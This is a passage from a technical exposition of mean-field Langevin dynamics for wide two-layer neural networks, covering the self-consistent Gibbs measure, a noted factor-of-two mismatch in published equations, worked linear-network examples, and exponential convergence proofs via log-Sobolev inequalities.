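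$$\partial_t\rho_t=\nabla\cdot\bigl(\rho_t\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\bigr)+\frac1\beta\Delta\rho_t .$$

In the same limit one neuron follows

$$d\theta_t=-\nabla\Psi(\theta_t;\rho_t)\,dt+\sqrt{2/\beta}\;dW_t,\qquad \rho_t=\text{the law of }\theta_t,$$

where $W_t$ is Brownian motion. This process is the mean-field Langevin dynamics. It differs from the motion of one particle in a fixed landscape only in that $\Psi$ depends on $\rho_t$. Each neuron's path is random, but $\rho_t$ is not, since independent kicks average out over a large population. Mei and colleagues extend their finite-time error bound to noisy SGD for $\beta\ge1$ and $\lambda\le1$, provided the initial distribution has tails no heavier than Gaussian.

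### A factor of two in the published equations

The update and the diffusion equation in the 2018 paper don't match. With a constant step size $s$, equal to half of the $\eta$ used here, Mei and colleagues multiply the gradient and the weight decay by $2s$ and add noise of size $\sqrt{2s/\beta}$. Their limiting equation is

$$\partial_t\rho_t=2\nabla\cdot(\rho_t\nabla\Psi)+\frac2\beta\Delta\rho_t .$$

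But noise of variance $2s/\beta$ produces the diffusion term $\frac1\beta\Delta\rho_t$, which is half the printed one. The printed equation requires noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{4s/\beta}$. The algorithm as printed has the equilibrium $\exp(-2\beta\Psi)$, which has a lower temperature than the paper's formula, $\exp(-\beta\Psi)$, gives.

The linear example of the previous section, where each neuron outputs $\theta x$, confirms this without any limit theorem. The data term in the update is the same for every neuron, so it cancels exactly from the deviation $\delta_i=\theta_i-\bar\theta$ of a neuron from the average $\bar\theta$. What remains is $\delta_i^{k+1}=(1-2\lambda s)\,\delta_i^k$ plus noise. If the noise has variance $q$ per step, the variance of $\delta_i$ settles at

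$$\frac{q}{1-(1-2\lambda s)^2}=\frac{q}{4\lambda s(1-\lambda s)} .$$

In a wide network, $q$ is nearly the variance of one kick. With the printed value $q=2s/\beta$ and a small step, the result is $1/(2\beta\lambda)$, which is half the value $1/(\beta\lambda)$ given by both the printed equation and the Gibbs formula.

The mismatch recurs in the supplement to that paper, in the 2019 paper by Mei and colleagues, and in the lecture notes of Montanari (2018), *One lecture on two-layer neural networks*. It does no harm to the theory of the equation itself, because the equation, the free energy and the Gibbs formula agree with one another. It matters to anyone who runs the printed update and compares a histogram of neurons with the formula, since the printed $\beta$ is half of the effective one. Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis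 of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, use the consistent pairing of a gradient step $\eta$ with noise $\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}$. (Nitanda and colleagues write $\lambda$ for the temperature $1/\beta$ and $\lambda'$ for the strength of the weight decay.)

### Minimising the free energy

The free energy of a parameter distribution is

$$F(\rho)=G(\rho)-\frac1\beta\mathrm{Ent}(\rho).$$

For a particle in a fixed landscape the average energy was linear in $\rho$, and one line of algebra identified the minimiser. $G$ is quadratic in $\rho$, so a different argument is necessary. Change $\rho$ to $\rho+\varepsilon\nu$, where $\nu$ has total mass zero. To first order in $\varepsilon$, the free energy changes by

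$$\varepsilon\int\Bigl[\Psi(\theta;\rho)+\frac1\beta\log\rho(\theta)\Bigr]\nu(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

At a minimum this is zero for every such $\nu$, which is possible only if the bracket is constant. Solving for the density gives the self-consistent Gibbs measure

$$\rho_*(\theta)=\frac1Z\,e^{-\beta\Psi(\theta;\rho_*)},\qquad Z=\int e^{-\beta\Psi(\theta;\rho_*)}\,d\theta .$$

Montanari calls this a self-consistent Boltzmann equation. Because $\rho_*$ appears on both sides, the equation defines it only implicitly. A solution $\rho_*$ is stationary by the same cancellation as for one particle, since $\rho_*\nabla\Psi+\frac1\beta\nabla\rho_*=0$ at every point.

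The derivation assumes that $\rho_*$ is positive everywhere, because $\nu$ cannot be negative where the density is zero. Mei and colleagues prove this positivity by contradiction. Suppose $\rho_*$ were zero on some region. Moving a small mass $\varepsilon$ into that region would change $G$ by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon$, but it would raise the entropy by about $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the entropy gain would outweigh the change in $G$ and the free energy would fall, which contradicts the fact that $\rho_*$ minimizes it. Even parameter values that make the network worse therefore have positive density.

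The equation also implies that, in general, the network keeps some error at equilibrium. If it fitted the data perfectly, only the weight-decay term of $\Psi$ would remain, and $\rho_*$ would be a normal distribution centred at zero, with variance $1/(\beta\lambda)$ in each coordinate. Unless a network with such neurons happens to fit the data, some error remains and makes $\rho_*$ differ from this normal distribution.

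### Convex in the distribution but not in the weights

Consider a single neuron with two parameters that outputs $uwx$, where the target is $x$ and $\mathbb E[x^2]=1$. The regularised risk is

$$G_1(u,w)=\tfrac12(1-uw)^2+\tfrac\lambda2(u^2+w^2).$$

$G_1$ equals $\lambda$ at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and $\tfrac12$ at their midpoint $(0,0)$. For $\lambda<\tfrac12$, the value at the midpoint is larger than at both ends, so $G_1$ is not convex.

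The halfway point between the two distributions places half of the neurons at $(1,1)$ and half at $(-1,-1)$. Every neuron outputs $x$, so the network still outputs $x$ and $G$ is still $\lambda$. Mixing distributions averages the outputs, unlike averaging parameters, which can ruin a network.

$G$ is convex whenever $R$ is, because the weight-decay term is linear in $\rho$. The network's output is also linear in $\rho$, so $G$ is convex for any loss that is convex in the output, such as the logistic loss used in classification, as Nitanda and colleagues and *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* both note. $G$ may have many minimisers, but the negative entropy term in $F$ is strictly convex, so $F$ has at most one.

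A self-consistent equation could still have further solutions that are not minimisers. Mei and colleagues exclude them directly. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ both solve it. Take the logarithm of each equation, subtract, and integrate against $\nu=\rho_1-\rho_2$. The normalising constants drop out because $\nu$ has total mass zero, and

$$\beta\iint U(\theta,\theta')\,\nu(d\theta)\,\nu(d\theta')+\int\bigl(\rho_1-\rho_2\bigr)\log\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_2}\,d\theta=0 .$$

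The double integral is the mean squared difference between the outputs of the two networks, so it is nonnegative. The other integral is also nonnegative, because its two factors always have the same sign. Both terms are therefore zero, and $\rho_1=\rho_2$.

Uniqueness applies to the distribution of the whole population of neurons, so the landscape $\Psi(\cdot;\rho_*)$ may still have many valleys. In that case $\rho_*$ has a peak in each valley, with more mass in the deeper and wider ones. Uniqueness also does not determine how fast training approaches $\rho_*$, which the next section covers.

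### Why the weights must decay

If $V$ and $U$ are bounded and $\lambda=0$, then $\Psi$ is bounded, so $Z$ is infinite, as it is for one particle with a bounded loss. The free energy has no minimum either, because spreading the neurons evenly over a ball of radius $r$ keeps $G$ bounded while the entropy grows like $D\log r$.

Trainable output weights, which make $\sigma_*$ unbounded, don't help. For a neuron $a\,\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle+b)$ and $\lambda=0$, the potential is linear in $a$:

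$$\Psi(a,b,w;\rho)=-a\;\mathbb E\bigl[(y-\hat y_\rho(x))\,\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle+b)\bigr].$$

The integral of $e^{-\beta\Psi}$ over $a$ is infinite for every $(b,w)$, even though the risk may rise steeply when all the output weights grow together. In an infinitely wide network, changing a single neuron's output weight does not affect the risk, so only a penalty can confine that weight.

When $\lambda>0$ and $V$ and $U$ are bounded, $Z$ is finite. Weight decay also ensures that a minimiser exists, because distributions with low free energy cannot have a large mean squared norm. Mei and colleagues take a sequence of distributions whose free energies approach the infimum. The bound on the norm keeps mass from escaping to infinity, so a subsequence converges, and its limit is the minimiser.

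In the linear example without weight decay, the average $\bar\theta$ approaches its target value, so the network's predictions settle down. The parameters never do, because the deviations $\delta_i$ perform unconstrained Brownian motion, and in a wide network their variance grows by $2t/\beta$ in time $t$.

### The linear network

Let the target in this example be $y=ax$, where $a$ is now the slope of the target and not an output weight, and let $\mathbb E[x^2]=1$. With $m$ for the mean of $\rho$,

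$$G(\rho)=\tfrac12(m-a)^2+\tfrac\lambda2\int\theta^2\,\rho(d\theta),\qquad \Psi(\theta;\rho)=-(a-m)\theta+\tfrac\lambda2\theta^2 .$$

For a given $m$, completing the square shows that $e^{-\beta\Psi}$ is proportional to a normal density with mean $(a-m)/\lambda$ and variance $1/(\beta\lambda)$. Self-consistency requires that this mean equal $m$, hence

$$\rho_*=\mathcal N\Bigl(\frac{a}{1+\lambda},\ \frac1{\beta\lambda}\Bigr).$$

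For $a=1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta=10$, the mean is 0.909 and the variance is 1. The variance depends only on the noise and the weight decay, so the data affect only the mean.

Solving the equation by iteration does not always lead to $\rho_*$. Each step computes the landscape for the current neurons and replaces their distribution with the Gibbs distribution for that landscape, which Nitanda and colleagues call the proximal Gibbs distribution. The limit $\rho_*$ is the only distribution that equals its own proximal Gibbs distribution. Here each step changes the mean from $m$ to $(1-m)/0.1$, so starting from 0 it becomes 10, then $-90$, then 910. Because the landscape is fixed during each step, every neuron moves to correct the same error, and their combined correction is many times too large. The mean-field Langevin dynamics avoids this because the landscape changes continuously as the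 neurons move.

### What the noise costs

Noise keeps the neurons from minimising the regularised risk exactly. The risk exceeds its minimum by an amount of order $D/\beta$, where $D$ is the number of parameters of one neuron. A variant of the proof by Mei and colleagues gives this bound by evaluating the free energy in two ways.

Take any distribution $\rho$ and displace each neuron by an independent Gaussian amount with variance $1/\beta$ in each coordinate. If $K$ bounds the curvature of $V$ and $U$, meaning the norm of their matrices of second derivatives, the displacement raises $G$ by at most $(D/\beta)(K+\lambda/2)$. The blurred distribution has at least the entropy of the blur itself, $\tfrac D2\log(2\pi e/\beta)$. Since $\rho_*$ has the lowest free energy of all distributions,

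$$F(\rho_*)\le G(\rho)+\frac D\beta\Bigl(K+\frac\lambda2\Bigr)-\frac{D}{2\beta}\log\frac{2\pi e}{\beta}.$$

In the other direction, the weight-decay term minus the entropy divided by $\beta$ is smallest for the normal distribution with variance $1/(\beta\lambda)$, and so

$$F(\rho_*)\ge\tfrac12R(\rho_*)-\frac D{2\beta}\log\frac{2\pi}{\beta\lambda}.$$

The logarithms of $\beta$ cancel when the two bounds are combined:

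$$R(\rho_*)\le\inf_\rho\Bigl\{R(\rho)+\lambda\int\|\theta\|^2d\rho\Bigr\}+\frac D\beta\Bigl(2K+\lambda+\log\frac1\lambda-1\Bigr).$$

With $K=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the last bracket is about 3.4. For neurons with 100 parameters each, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 then requires $\beta\approx34{,}000$. This means very little noise, but the required $\beta$ does not grow with the width.

The comparison here is with the regularised risk, whereas Theorem 4 in the main text of Mei and colleagues has the lowest unregularised risk of an $N$-neuron network on the right-hand side. Their supplement proves the regularised version, and their next theorem uses it too. The difference matters, for example, in the linear network with $a=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, where the risk of $\rho_*$ is $(1-0.909)^2\approx0.008$ for every $\beta$, while a network with mean parameter 1 has zero risk. Weight decay causes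 this gap, and no bound that vanishes as $\beta\to\infty$ can cover it. The linear neuron is unbounded, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but replacing $\theta$ by $\tanh\theta$ and halving the target slope makes it bounded and leaves a similar gap.

The weight decay has to shrink along with the noise to close the gap. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* does this by measuring entropy relative to a fixed Gibbs measure instead of volume. If that measure is the standard normal distribution, this amounts to setting $\lambda=1/\beta$. The paper proves that the minimiser's risk then tends to the lowest possible value as the noise vanishes. In the linear network, the mean tends to $a$, so the fit becomes perfect in the limit, while the variance of the neurons, $1/(\beta\lambda)$, stays at 1.

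### Three meanings of exp(−βL)

The shorthand "SGD converges to $\exp(-\beta L)$" doesn't specify what $L$ is or which space the distribution is defined on. The self-consistent measure $\rho_*$ is a distribution on $\mathbb R^D$ for the parameters of one neuron, while the joint Gibbs measure is a distribution on $\mathbb R^{ND}$ for the parameters of all $N$ neurons.

The joint measure treats the whole network as one particle. The gradient of $N G_N$ with respect to $\theta_i$ is exactly $\nabla\Psi(\theta_i;\hat\rho^{(N)})$. With exact gradients and vanishing steps, the $N$ neurons therefore perform ordinary Langevin dynamics in the fixed landscape $N G_N$, an observation that *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* makes for general convex losses. Chizat defines the algorithm this way from the outset, as noisy gradient descent on $G_N$ with the gradient multiplied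 by $N$. The stationary law is

$$\mu_N(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N)\propto\exp\bigl(-\beta N\,G_N(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N)\bigr).$$

This is an explicit formula with no self-consistency in it. Minibatches and finite steps make the stationary law of actual noisy SGD slightly different.

The factor $N$ appears in the exponent because the update multiplies the gradient of $G_N$ by $N$ but leaves the noise unchanged. The network therefore samples $G_N$ at inverse temperature $\beta N$. The increase in $G_N$ due to noise does not grow with the width, because there are $N$ times as many parameters at $1/N$ of the temperature. If the exponent were $-\beta G_N$, the variance of one neuron in the linear network would be roughly $N/(\beta\lambda)$, which grows without limit as the network widens.

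A counting argument connects $\mu_N$ with $\rho_*$. The set of parameter lists whose histogram is close to $\rho$ has a volume that grows like $e^{N\,\mathrm{Ent}(\rho)}$, and each list in it has a weight of about $e^{-\beta N G(\rho)}$. Their total weight is therefore about $e^{-\beta N F(\rho)}$. Since $\rho_*$ is the only minimiser of $F$, almost all the probability is on histograms close to $\rho_*$ when $N$ is large.

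The common mistake is to put the loss of a one-neuron network in the exponent, which gives $\exp(-\beta G_1(\theta))$. To see where this goes wrong, fix all the neurons except the $i$-th in the joint measure. The part of $N G_N$ that depends on $\theta_i$ is

$$V(\theta_i)+\frac1N\sum_{j\ne i}U(\theta_i,\theta_j)+\frac1{2N}U(\theta_i,\theta_i)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta_i\|^2 .$$

When $N=1$, the sum is empty but the self-interaction $\tfrac12U(\theta,\theta)$ remains, so the expression is $G_1$ up to a constant. As $N$ grows, the self-interaction disappears, the sum tends to $\int U(\theta_i,\theta')\,\rho_*(d\theta')$, and the expression becomes $\Psi(\theta_i;\rho_*)$. So $\exp(-\beta G_1)$ is the equilibrium of a network with one neuron but does not describe one neuron in a wide network.

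| Distribution | Exponent | Space | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent Gibbs measure | $-\beta\Psi(\theta;\rho_*)$ | $\mathbb R^D$ | One neuron in an infinitely wide network |
| Joint Gibbs measure | $-\beta N G_N$ | $\mathbb R^{ND}$ | All the neurons of a network of width $N$ |
| One-neuron-network law | $-\beta G_1(\theta)$ | $\mathbb R^D$ | A network whose only neuron is $\theta$ |

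### From one neuron to many

For the linear network we can calculate the law of one neuron at every width. Splitting the parameters into their average and the deviations from it gives

$$\beta N G_N=\frac{\beta N}2\bigl[(\bar\theta-a)^2+\lambda\bar\theta^2\bigr]+\frac{\beta\lambda}2\sum_{i=1}^N(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^2 .$$

Under the joint measure the average and the deviations are therefore independent. The average is normal with mean $a/(1+\lambda)$ and variance $1/(\beta N(1+\lambda))$. Each deviation has variance $(1-1/N)/(\beta\lambda)$. Adding the two variances gives

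$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta_i)=\frac1{\beta\lambda}\Bigl(1-\frac1{N(1+\lambda)}\Bigr).$$

This equals the variance under the mistaken law, $1/(\beta(1+\lambda))$, at $N=1$. It tends to the variance under $\rho_*$, $1/(\beta\lambda)$, as $N\to\infty$. For $a=1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta=10$, the mean is 0.909 at every width, and the other quantities are as follows.

| Width $N$ | Variance of one neuron | Correlation of two neurons | Standard deviation of the network's slope $\bar\theta$ |
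|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | – | 0.302 |
| 2 | 0.545 | −0.833 | 0.213 |
| 10 | 0.909 | −0.100 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.991 | −0.009 | 0.030 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A single neuron cannot move without changing the network's output, so the loss tightly constrains it. Two neurons can move in opposite directions and leave the output unchanged, which explains their strong negative correlation. With $N$ neurons, the loss constrains one of the $N$ independent directions in parameter space, and weight decay alone constrains the other $N-1$. In a wide network, each neuron's variance is therefore almost 1, its value under weight decay alone, although the network's slope hardly fluctuates.

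Here the mistaken law is too narrow by a factor of eleven but has the correct mean and the correct shape. For the neuron $uwx$ it has the wrong shape as well. Let $m$ now be the average of $uw$ over the neurons, and let $c=1-m$ be the remaining error in the slope. The neuron potential is

$$\Psi(u,w;\rho)=-c\,uw+\tfrac\lambda2(u^2+w^2),$$

so $\rho_*$ is a normal distribution centred at the origin, provided that $|c|<\lambda$, since otherwise $Z$ is infinite. The covariance of $u$ and $w$ under this distribution is $c/(\beta(\lambda^2-c^2))$, and self-consistency requires it to equal $1-c$. For $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta=10$ the solution is $c\approx0.060$. Both parameters have mean zero, variance of about 1.56 and a correlation of about 0.60, and the network's slope is 0.94.

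The law $\exp(-\beta G_1)$ with the same constants has two peaks, at $u=w\approx0.95$ and $u=w\approx-0.95$. Its density at the origin is 57 times lower than at the peaks, because a one-neuron network with $u=w=0$ outputs zero. The density of $\rho_*$ is instead highest at the origin, so a histogram of a wide network's neurons would show one elongated cloud centred there. In a wide network, a neuron with $u=w=0$ adds little to the error, because the other neurons supply the output, and it adds no weight-decay penalty.

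## Why the distribution converges, and at what rate

The self-consistent Gibbs measure $\rho_*$ is the only stationary distribution of the mean-field Langevin dynamics, but this alone does not imply that the distribution of neurons converges to it. The proof of convergence uses the free energy, which decreases until the distribution stops changing.

### How the free energy falls

Since $\Delta\rho=\nabla\cdot(\rho\nabla\log\rho)$, the diffusion equation is also a transport equation:

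$$\partial_t\rho_t=-\nabla\cdot(\rho_tv_t),\qquad v_t=-\nabla\Bigl[\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)+\frac1\beta\log\rho_t(\theta)\Bigr].$$

The distribution changes as if every neuron at $\theta$ moved with the velocity $v_t(\theta)$. The bracket is, up to a constant, the first variation of $F$. The chain rule and an integration by parts therefore give

$$\frac{d}{dt}F(\rho_t)=\int\Bigl[\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)+\frac1\beta\log\rho_t\Bigr]\partial_t\rho_t\,d\theta=-\int\|v_t(\theta)\|^2\rho_t(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

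The free energy falls at a rate equal to the mean squared velocity. It stops falling only when $v_t$ is zero everywhere. The bracket is then constant, so $\rho_t$ solves the self-consistent equation.

The calculation takes one line if the derivatives exist, but proving that they exist takes most of the work. Mei and colleagues assume that $V$ and $U$ have four continuous derivatives and prove that $\rho_t$ is then smooth and strictly positive for all $t>0$. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* derives the same identity for general smooth losses by following the path of a neuron backwards in time. Neither derivation uses convexity.

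### Convergence without a rate

The free energy is bounded below, so the mean squared velocity has a finite integral over all time. The Wasserstein distance that $\rho_t$ travels between times $t$ and $t+1$ is at most the square root of the integral over that interval, so it tends to zero. This slowing does not by itself imply that $\rho_t$ converges.

Theorem 4 of Mei and colleagues closes this gap with a compactness argument. Weight decay bounds the mean squared norm of the neurons for all time, so every sequence of times has a subsequence along which $\rho_t$ converges to some distribution $\rho_\infty$. Shifting each of these times by less than one unit leaves the limit unchanged, and we can choose the shifts so that the mean squared velocity tends to zero. The landscapes $\Psi(\cdot;\rho_t)$ also converge, and the slope of the ratio of $\rho_t$ to $\exp(-\beta\Psi(\theta;\rho_\infty))$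 tends to zero. A Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function by its mean squared slope, then shows that the ratio becomes constant. So $\rho_\infty$ solves the self-consistent equation, whose only solution is $\rho_*$. Since every convergent subsequence has this same limit, $\rho_t\to\rho_*$. The argument gives no rate, because compactness guarantees that a convergent subsequence exists but does not bound how quickly it converges.

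*Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* allows any smooth convex loss and a more general regulariser. Its proof uses LaSalle's invariance principle, a standard tool for dynamical systems with a decreasing energy. The dynamics maps the set of the trajectory's limit points onto itself. Some limit point therefore flows into the one with the lowest free energy, and the flow continues from there without leaving the set, so the free energy cannot fall any further. By the dissipation identity, the velocity at this lowest-energy point is zero, so the point is $\rho_*$. A further inequality, which bounds relative entropy in terms of Wasserstein distance and slopes, extends the convergence from a subsequence to the whole trajectory. The convergence is in Wasserstein distance and holds if the initial distribution has a finite moment of some order above two.

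The same paper points out that an exponential rate was already available for strong regularisation, from a theorem of Eberle, Guillin and Zimmer. For two solutions $\rho_t$ and $\rho_t'$, that theorem gives

$$W_1(\rho_t,\rho_t')\le C\,e^{-(\gamma-\ell)t}\,W_1(\rho_0,\rho_0'),$$

where $W_1$ is the average distance that mass travels under the cheapest plan. The number $\gamma$ is the rate at which noise and regularisation bring two solutions together, and $\ell$ measures how strongly the force on one neuron depends on the distribution of the others. The bound is useful only if $\gamma>\ell$. It takes the size of the interaction into account but not its direction, and this is a serious loss. In the linear network, $\gamma=\lambda$ and $\ell=1$, so the bound requires $\lambda>1$. But the interaction in that network pulls the average parameter towards its equilibrium value and speeds up convergence.

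### The proximal Gibbs distribution and the log-Sobolev inequality

In 2022, Nitanda and colleagues and Chizat independently found a short proof that uses the convexity of $G$ and gives an exponential rate for any $\lambda>0$ and any finite $\beta$. Its main device is the proximal Gibbs distribution, the equilibrium for the landscape frozen at the current $\rho$:

$$\pi_\rho(\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\rho)}\,e^{-\beta\Psi(\theta;\rho)},\qquad Z(\rho)=\int e^{-\beta\Psi(\theta;\rho)}\,d\theta .$$

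Because $\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho)=-\frac1\beta\nabla\log\pi_\rho(\theta)$, the velocity is $v_t=-\frac1\beta\nabla\log(\rho_t/\pi_{\rho_t})$, and the dissipation identity becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}F(\rho_t)=-\frac1{\beta^2}\,\mathcal I(\rho_t\,|\,\pi_{\rho_t}),\qquad \mathcal I(\rho\,|\,\pi)=\int\Bigl\|\nabla\log\frac{\rho}{\pi}\Bigr\|^2\rho\,d\theta .$$

The quantity $\mathcal I$, the relative Fisher information, measures how steeply the ratio of the two densities varies from place to place.

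A distribution $\pi$ satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant $\kappa>0$ if, for every $\rho$,

$$\mathcal H(\rho\,|\,\pi)\le\frac1{2\kappa}\,\mathcal I(\rho\,|\,\pi).$$

A normal distribution with variance $s^2$ in each coordinate has $\kappa=1/s^2$. The constant cannot be larger, because shifting this distribution by a vector of length $r$ gives a relative entropy of $r^2/2s^2$ and a relative Fisher information of $r^2/s^4$, which makes the two sides of the inequality equal. For a distribution with two well-separated peaks, $\kappa$ is tiny. If $\rho$ has the right shape in each peak but the wrong share of the mass, the ratio $\rho/\pi$ varies only between the peaks, where there is so little mass that the variation contributes little to $\mathcal I$.

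For one particle in a fixed landscape, $\pi_\rho$ is always the Gibbs measure $\pi$, and the free-energy gap is exactly $\frac1\beta\mathcal H(\rho\,|\,\pi)$. The log-Sobolev inequality then implies that the gap falls at a rate at least proportional to its size, which completes the proof in that case. With interacting neurons, $\pi_{\rho_t}$ changes during training, so relating $\mathcal H(\rho_t\,|\,\pi_{\rho_t})$ to the free-energy gap needs another argument.

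### Two entropy bounds on the free-energy gap

The gap lies between two relative entropies:

$$\frac1\beta\mathcal H(\rho\,|\,\rho_*)\;\le\;F(\rho)-F(\rho_*)\;\le\;\frac1\beta\mathcal H(\rho\,|\,\pi_\rho).$$

Chizat calls this the entropy sandwich. For squared error, both bounds follow from exact formulas. $G$ is quadratic, so for any two distributions

$$G(\rho')=G(\rho)+\int\Psi(\theta;\rho)\,(\rho'-\rho)\,d\theta+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat y_{\rho'}(x)-\hat y_\rho(x))^2\bigr].$$

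Let $Q=\mathbb E[(\hat y_\rho(x)-\hat y_{\rho_*}(x))^2]$ be the mean squared difference between the outputs of the current network and the equilibrium network. Expand $G(\rho)$ around $\rho_*$ and replace $\Psi(\theta;\rho_*)$ by $-\frac1\beta\log\rho_*$ plus a constant. With the entropy terms included, this gives

$$F(\rho)-F(\rho_*)=\frac1\beta\mathcal H(\rho\,|\,\rho_*)+\tfrac12Q .$$

Now expand $G(\rho_*)$ around $\rho$ instead, and replace $\Psi(\theta;\rho)$ by $-\frac1\beta\log\pi_\rho$ plus a constant:

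$$F(\rho)-F(\rho_*)=\frac1\beta\mathcal H(\rho\,|\,\pi_\rho)-\frac1\beta\mathcal H(\rho_*\,|\,\pi_\rho)-\tfrac12Q .$$

$Q$ and the relative entropy of $\rho_*$ are nonnegative, so dropping them gives the two bounds. For another convex loss, different nonnegative quantities replace $\tfrac12Q$, because a convex function lies above its tangents.

The bounds can be far apart, even for the linear network. Let $\delta$ be the distance of the average parameter from its equilibrium value, and suppose the variance is already at equilibrium. With $\lambda=0.1$, the lower bound is $0.05\,\delta^2$, the gap is $0.55\,\delta^2$ and the upper bound is $6.05\,\delta^2$. The upper bound is loose because $\pi_\rho$ overshoots the equilibrium by a factor of ten, as in the diverging iteration of the previous section. Nitanda and colleagues show the same pattern in a one-dimensional example with tanh neurons,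 where $\rho_t$ and $\pi_{\rho_t}$ approach $\rho_*$ from opposite directions.

### The exponential rate

Suppose that every proximal Gibbs distribution satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with the same constant $\kappa$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(F(\rho_t)-F(\rho_*)\bigr)=-\frac1{\beta^2}\mathcal I(\rho_t\,|\,\pi_{\rho_t})\le-\frac{2\kappa}{\beta^2}\mathcal H(\rho_t\,|\,\pi_{\rho_t})\le-\frac{2\kappa}{\beta}\bigl(F(\rho_t)-F(\rho_*)\bigr).$$

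The first inequality is the log-Sobolev inequality and the second is the upper entropy bound. Integrating over time gives the theorem:

$$F(\rho_t)-F(\rho_*)\le e^{-2\kappa t/\beta}\bigl(F(\rho_0)-F(\rho_*)\bigr).$$

By the lower entropy bound, the relative entropy $\mathcal H(\rho_t\,|\,\rho_*)$ of the neuron distribution is at most $\beta$ times the free-energy gap, so it decays at the same rate. A log-Sobolev inequality also implies Talagrand's inequality, $W_2(\rho,\rho_*)^2\le\frac2\kappa\mathcal H(\rho\,|\,\rho_*)$, so the Wasserstein distance decays at the rate $\kappa/\beta$. For squared error, the exact formula also implies that the mean squared difference between the network's outputs and those at equilibrium is at most twice the free-energy gap.

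The proof uses convexity only in the entropy bounds, but it does not work without it. An example is a system of particles that attract each other, with $G(\rho)=-\frac c2m^2+\frac\lambda2\int\theta^2d\rho$, where $m$ is the mean of $\rho$ and $c>\lambda$. Every frozen landscape is a parabola with curvature $\lambda$, so every $\pi_\rho$ is a normal distribution that satisfies the log-Sobolev inequality with the same constant $\kappa=\beta\lambda$. Yet $m$ grows like $e^{(c-\lambda)t}$ and the free energy has no minimum. The log-Sobolev inequality ensures that the neurons redistribute themselves quickly enough within each landscape, while convexity ensures that the landscape's response to their movement doesn't amplify it.

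### Which networks satisfy the conditions

For a two-layer network, the theorem holds under four conditions.

- Each neuron's output is a bounded and smooth function of its parameters.
- The loss is convex in the network's output. Squared error with bounded targets and the logistic loss both qualify.
- The regulariser confines the neurons, as weight decay with $\lambda>0$ does.
- The initial free energy is finite, which requires a density with finite entropy and a finite mean squared norm.

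The last condition is mild. It excludes starting all the neurons at a single point, but the noise immediately spreads out such a distribution. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* proves that the entropy is finite at every later time, so the theorem applies from any such time onward.

Boundedness is a much stronger restriction. Networks with tanh or sigmoid neurons and fixed output weights satisfy it, but practitioners normally train the output weights too, which makes the neurons unbounded. To make the proof work, *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* changes the network by replacing the output weight $a$ with a smooth bounded function of $a$, so that very large output weights have no additional effect.

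ReLU neurons are unbounded even when their output weights are fixed, and their derivative is discontinuous. When the output weights are trained, the proximal Gibbs distribution $\pi_\rho$, which is the proof's main tool, may also not exist. The data term and the weight decay then both grow quadratically, so $\Psi(s\theta;\rho)=s^2\Psi(\theta;\rho)$ for every $s>0$. If $\Psi$ is negative at some $\theta$, it tends to minus infinity along a cone of directions, so $Z(\rho)$ is infinite and $\pi_\rho$ doesn't exist. This happens whenever some neuron would reduce the error by more than its weight decay adds to the objective. The neuron $uwx$ of the previous section has the same scaling. With $\lambda=0.1$, its proximal Gibbs distribution exists only when the remaining error in the slope is below 0.1, but a network whose initial output is zero starts with an error of 1.

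Chizat shows that strong weight decay can compensate for quadratic growth in a smooth case. If each neuron outputs $\langle\theta,x\rangle^2$ and the derivative of the loss is at most $M$ in absolute value, a uniform log-Sobolev inequality holds when $\lambda>2M\,\mathbb E\langle u,x\rangle^2$ for every unit vector $u$. For the logistic loss ($M=1$) and inputs with variance one in every direction, this condition is $\lambda>2$. Weight decay that strong would suppress most of what such a network could learn.

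Chizat also notes that the noise may harm performance on new data. The analysis does not account for whatever structure makes some networks converge in practice without noise.

### A value for the constant

Two classical criteria give an explicit $\kappa$ for bounded neurons. The Bakry–Émery criterion gives $\kappa\ge c$ for a density of the form $e^{-f}$ if the curvature of $f$ is at least $c$ in every direction at every point. The weight-decay part of the proximal Gibbs distribution, $e^{-\beta\lambda\|\theta\|^2/2}$, therefore has $\kappa=\beta\lambda$.

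The Holley–Stroock criterion adds the data. If $\pi$ has constant $\kappa$ and $\tilde\pi$ is proportional to $e^{-\psi}\pi$ with $\psi$ bounded, then $\tilde\pi$ has a constant of at least $\kappa\,e^{-(\sup\psi-\inf\psi)}$. The proof is short. With $f=\rho/\tilde\pi$, the relative entropy is

$$\mathcal H(\rho\,|\,\tilde\pi)=\min_{c>0}\int\Bigl(f\log\frac fc-f+c\Bigr)\tilde\pi\,d\theta .$$

The integrand is never negative, so its integral against $\tilde\pi$ is at most the largest value of $\tilde\pi/\pi$ times its integral against $\pi$. The log-Sobolev inequality for $\pi$ bounds the integral against $\pi$ by $\frac1{2\kappa}\int(\|\nabla f\|^2/f)\,\pi\,d\theta$. Replacing $\pi$ by $\tilde\pi$ in this bound adds a second factor, the largest value of $\pi/\tilde\pi$. The product of the two factors is $e^{\sup\psi-\inf\psi}$.

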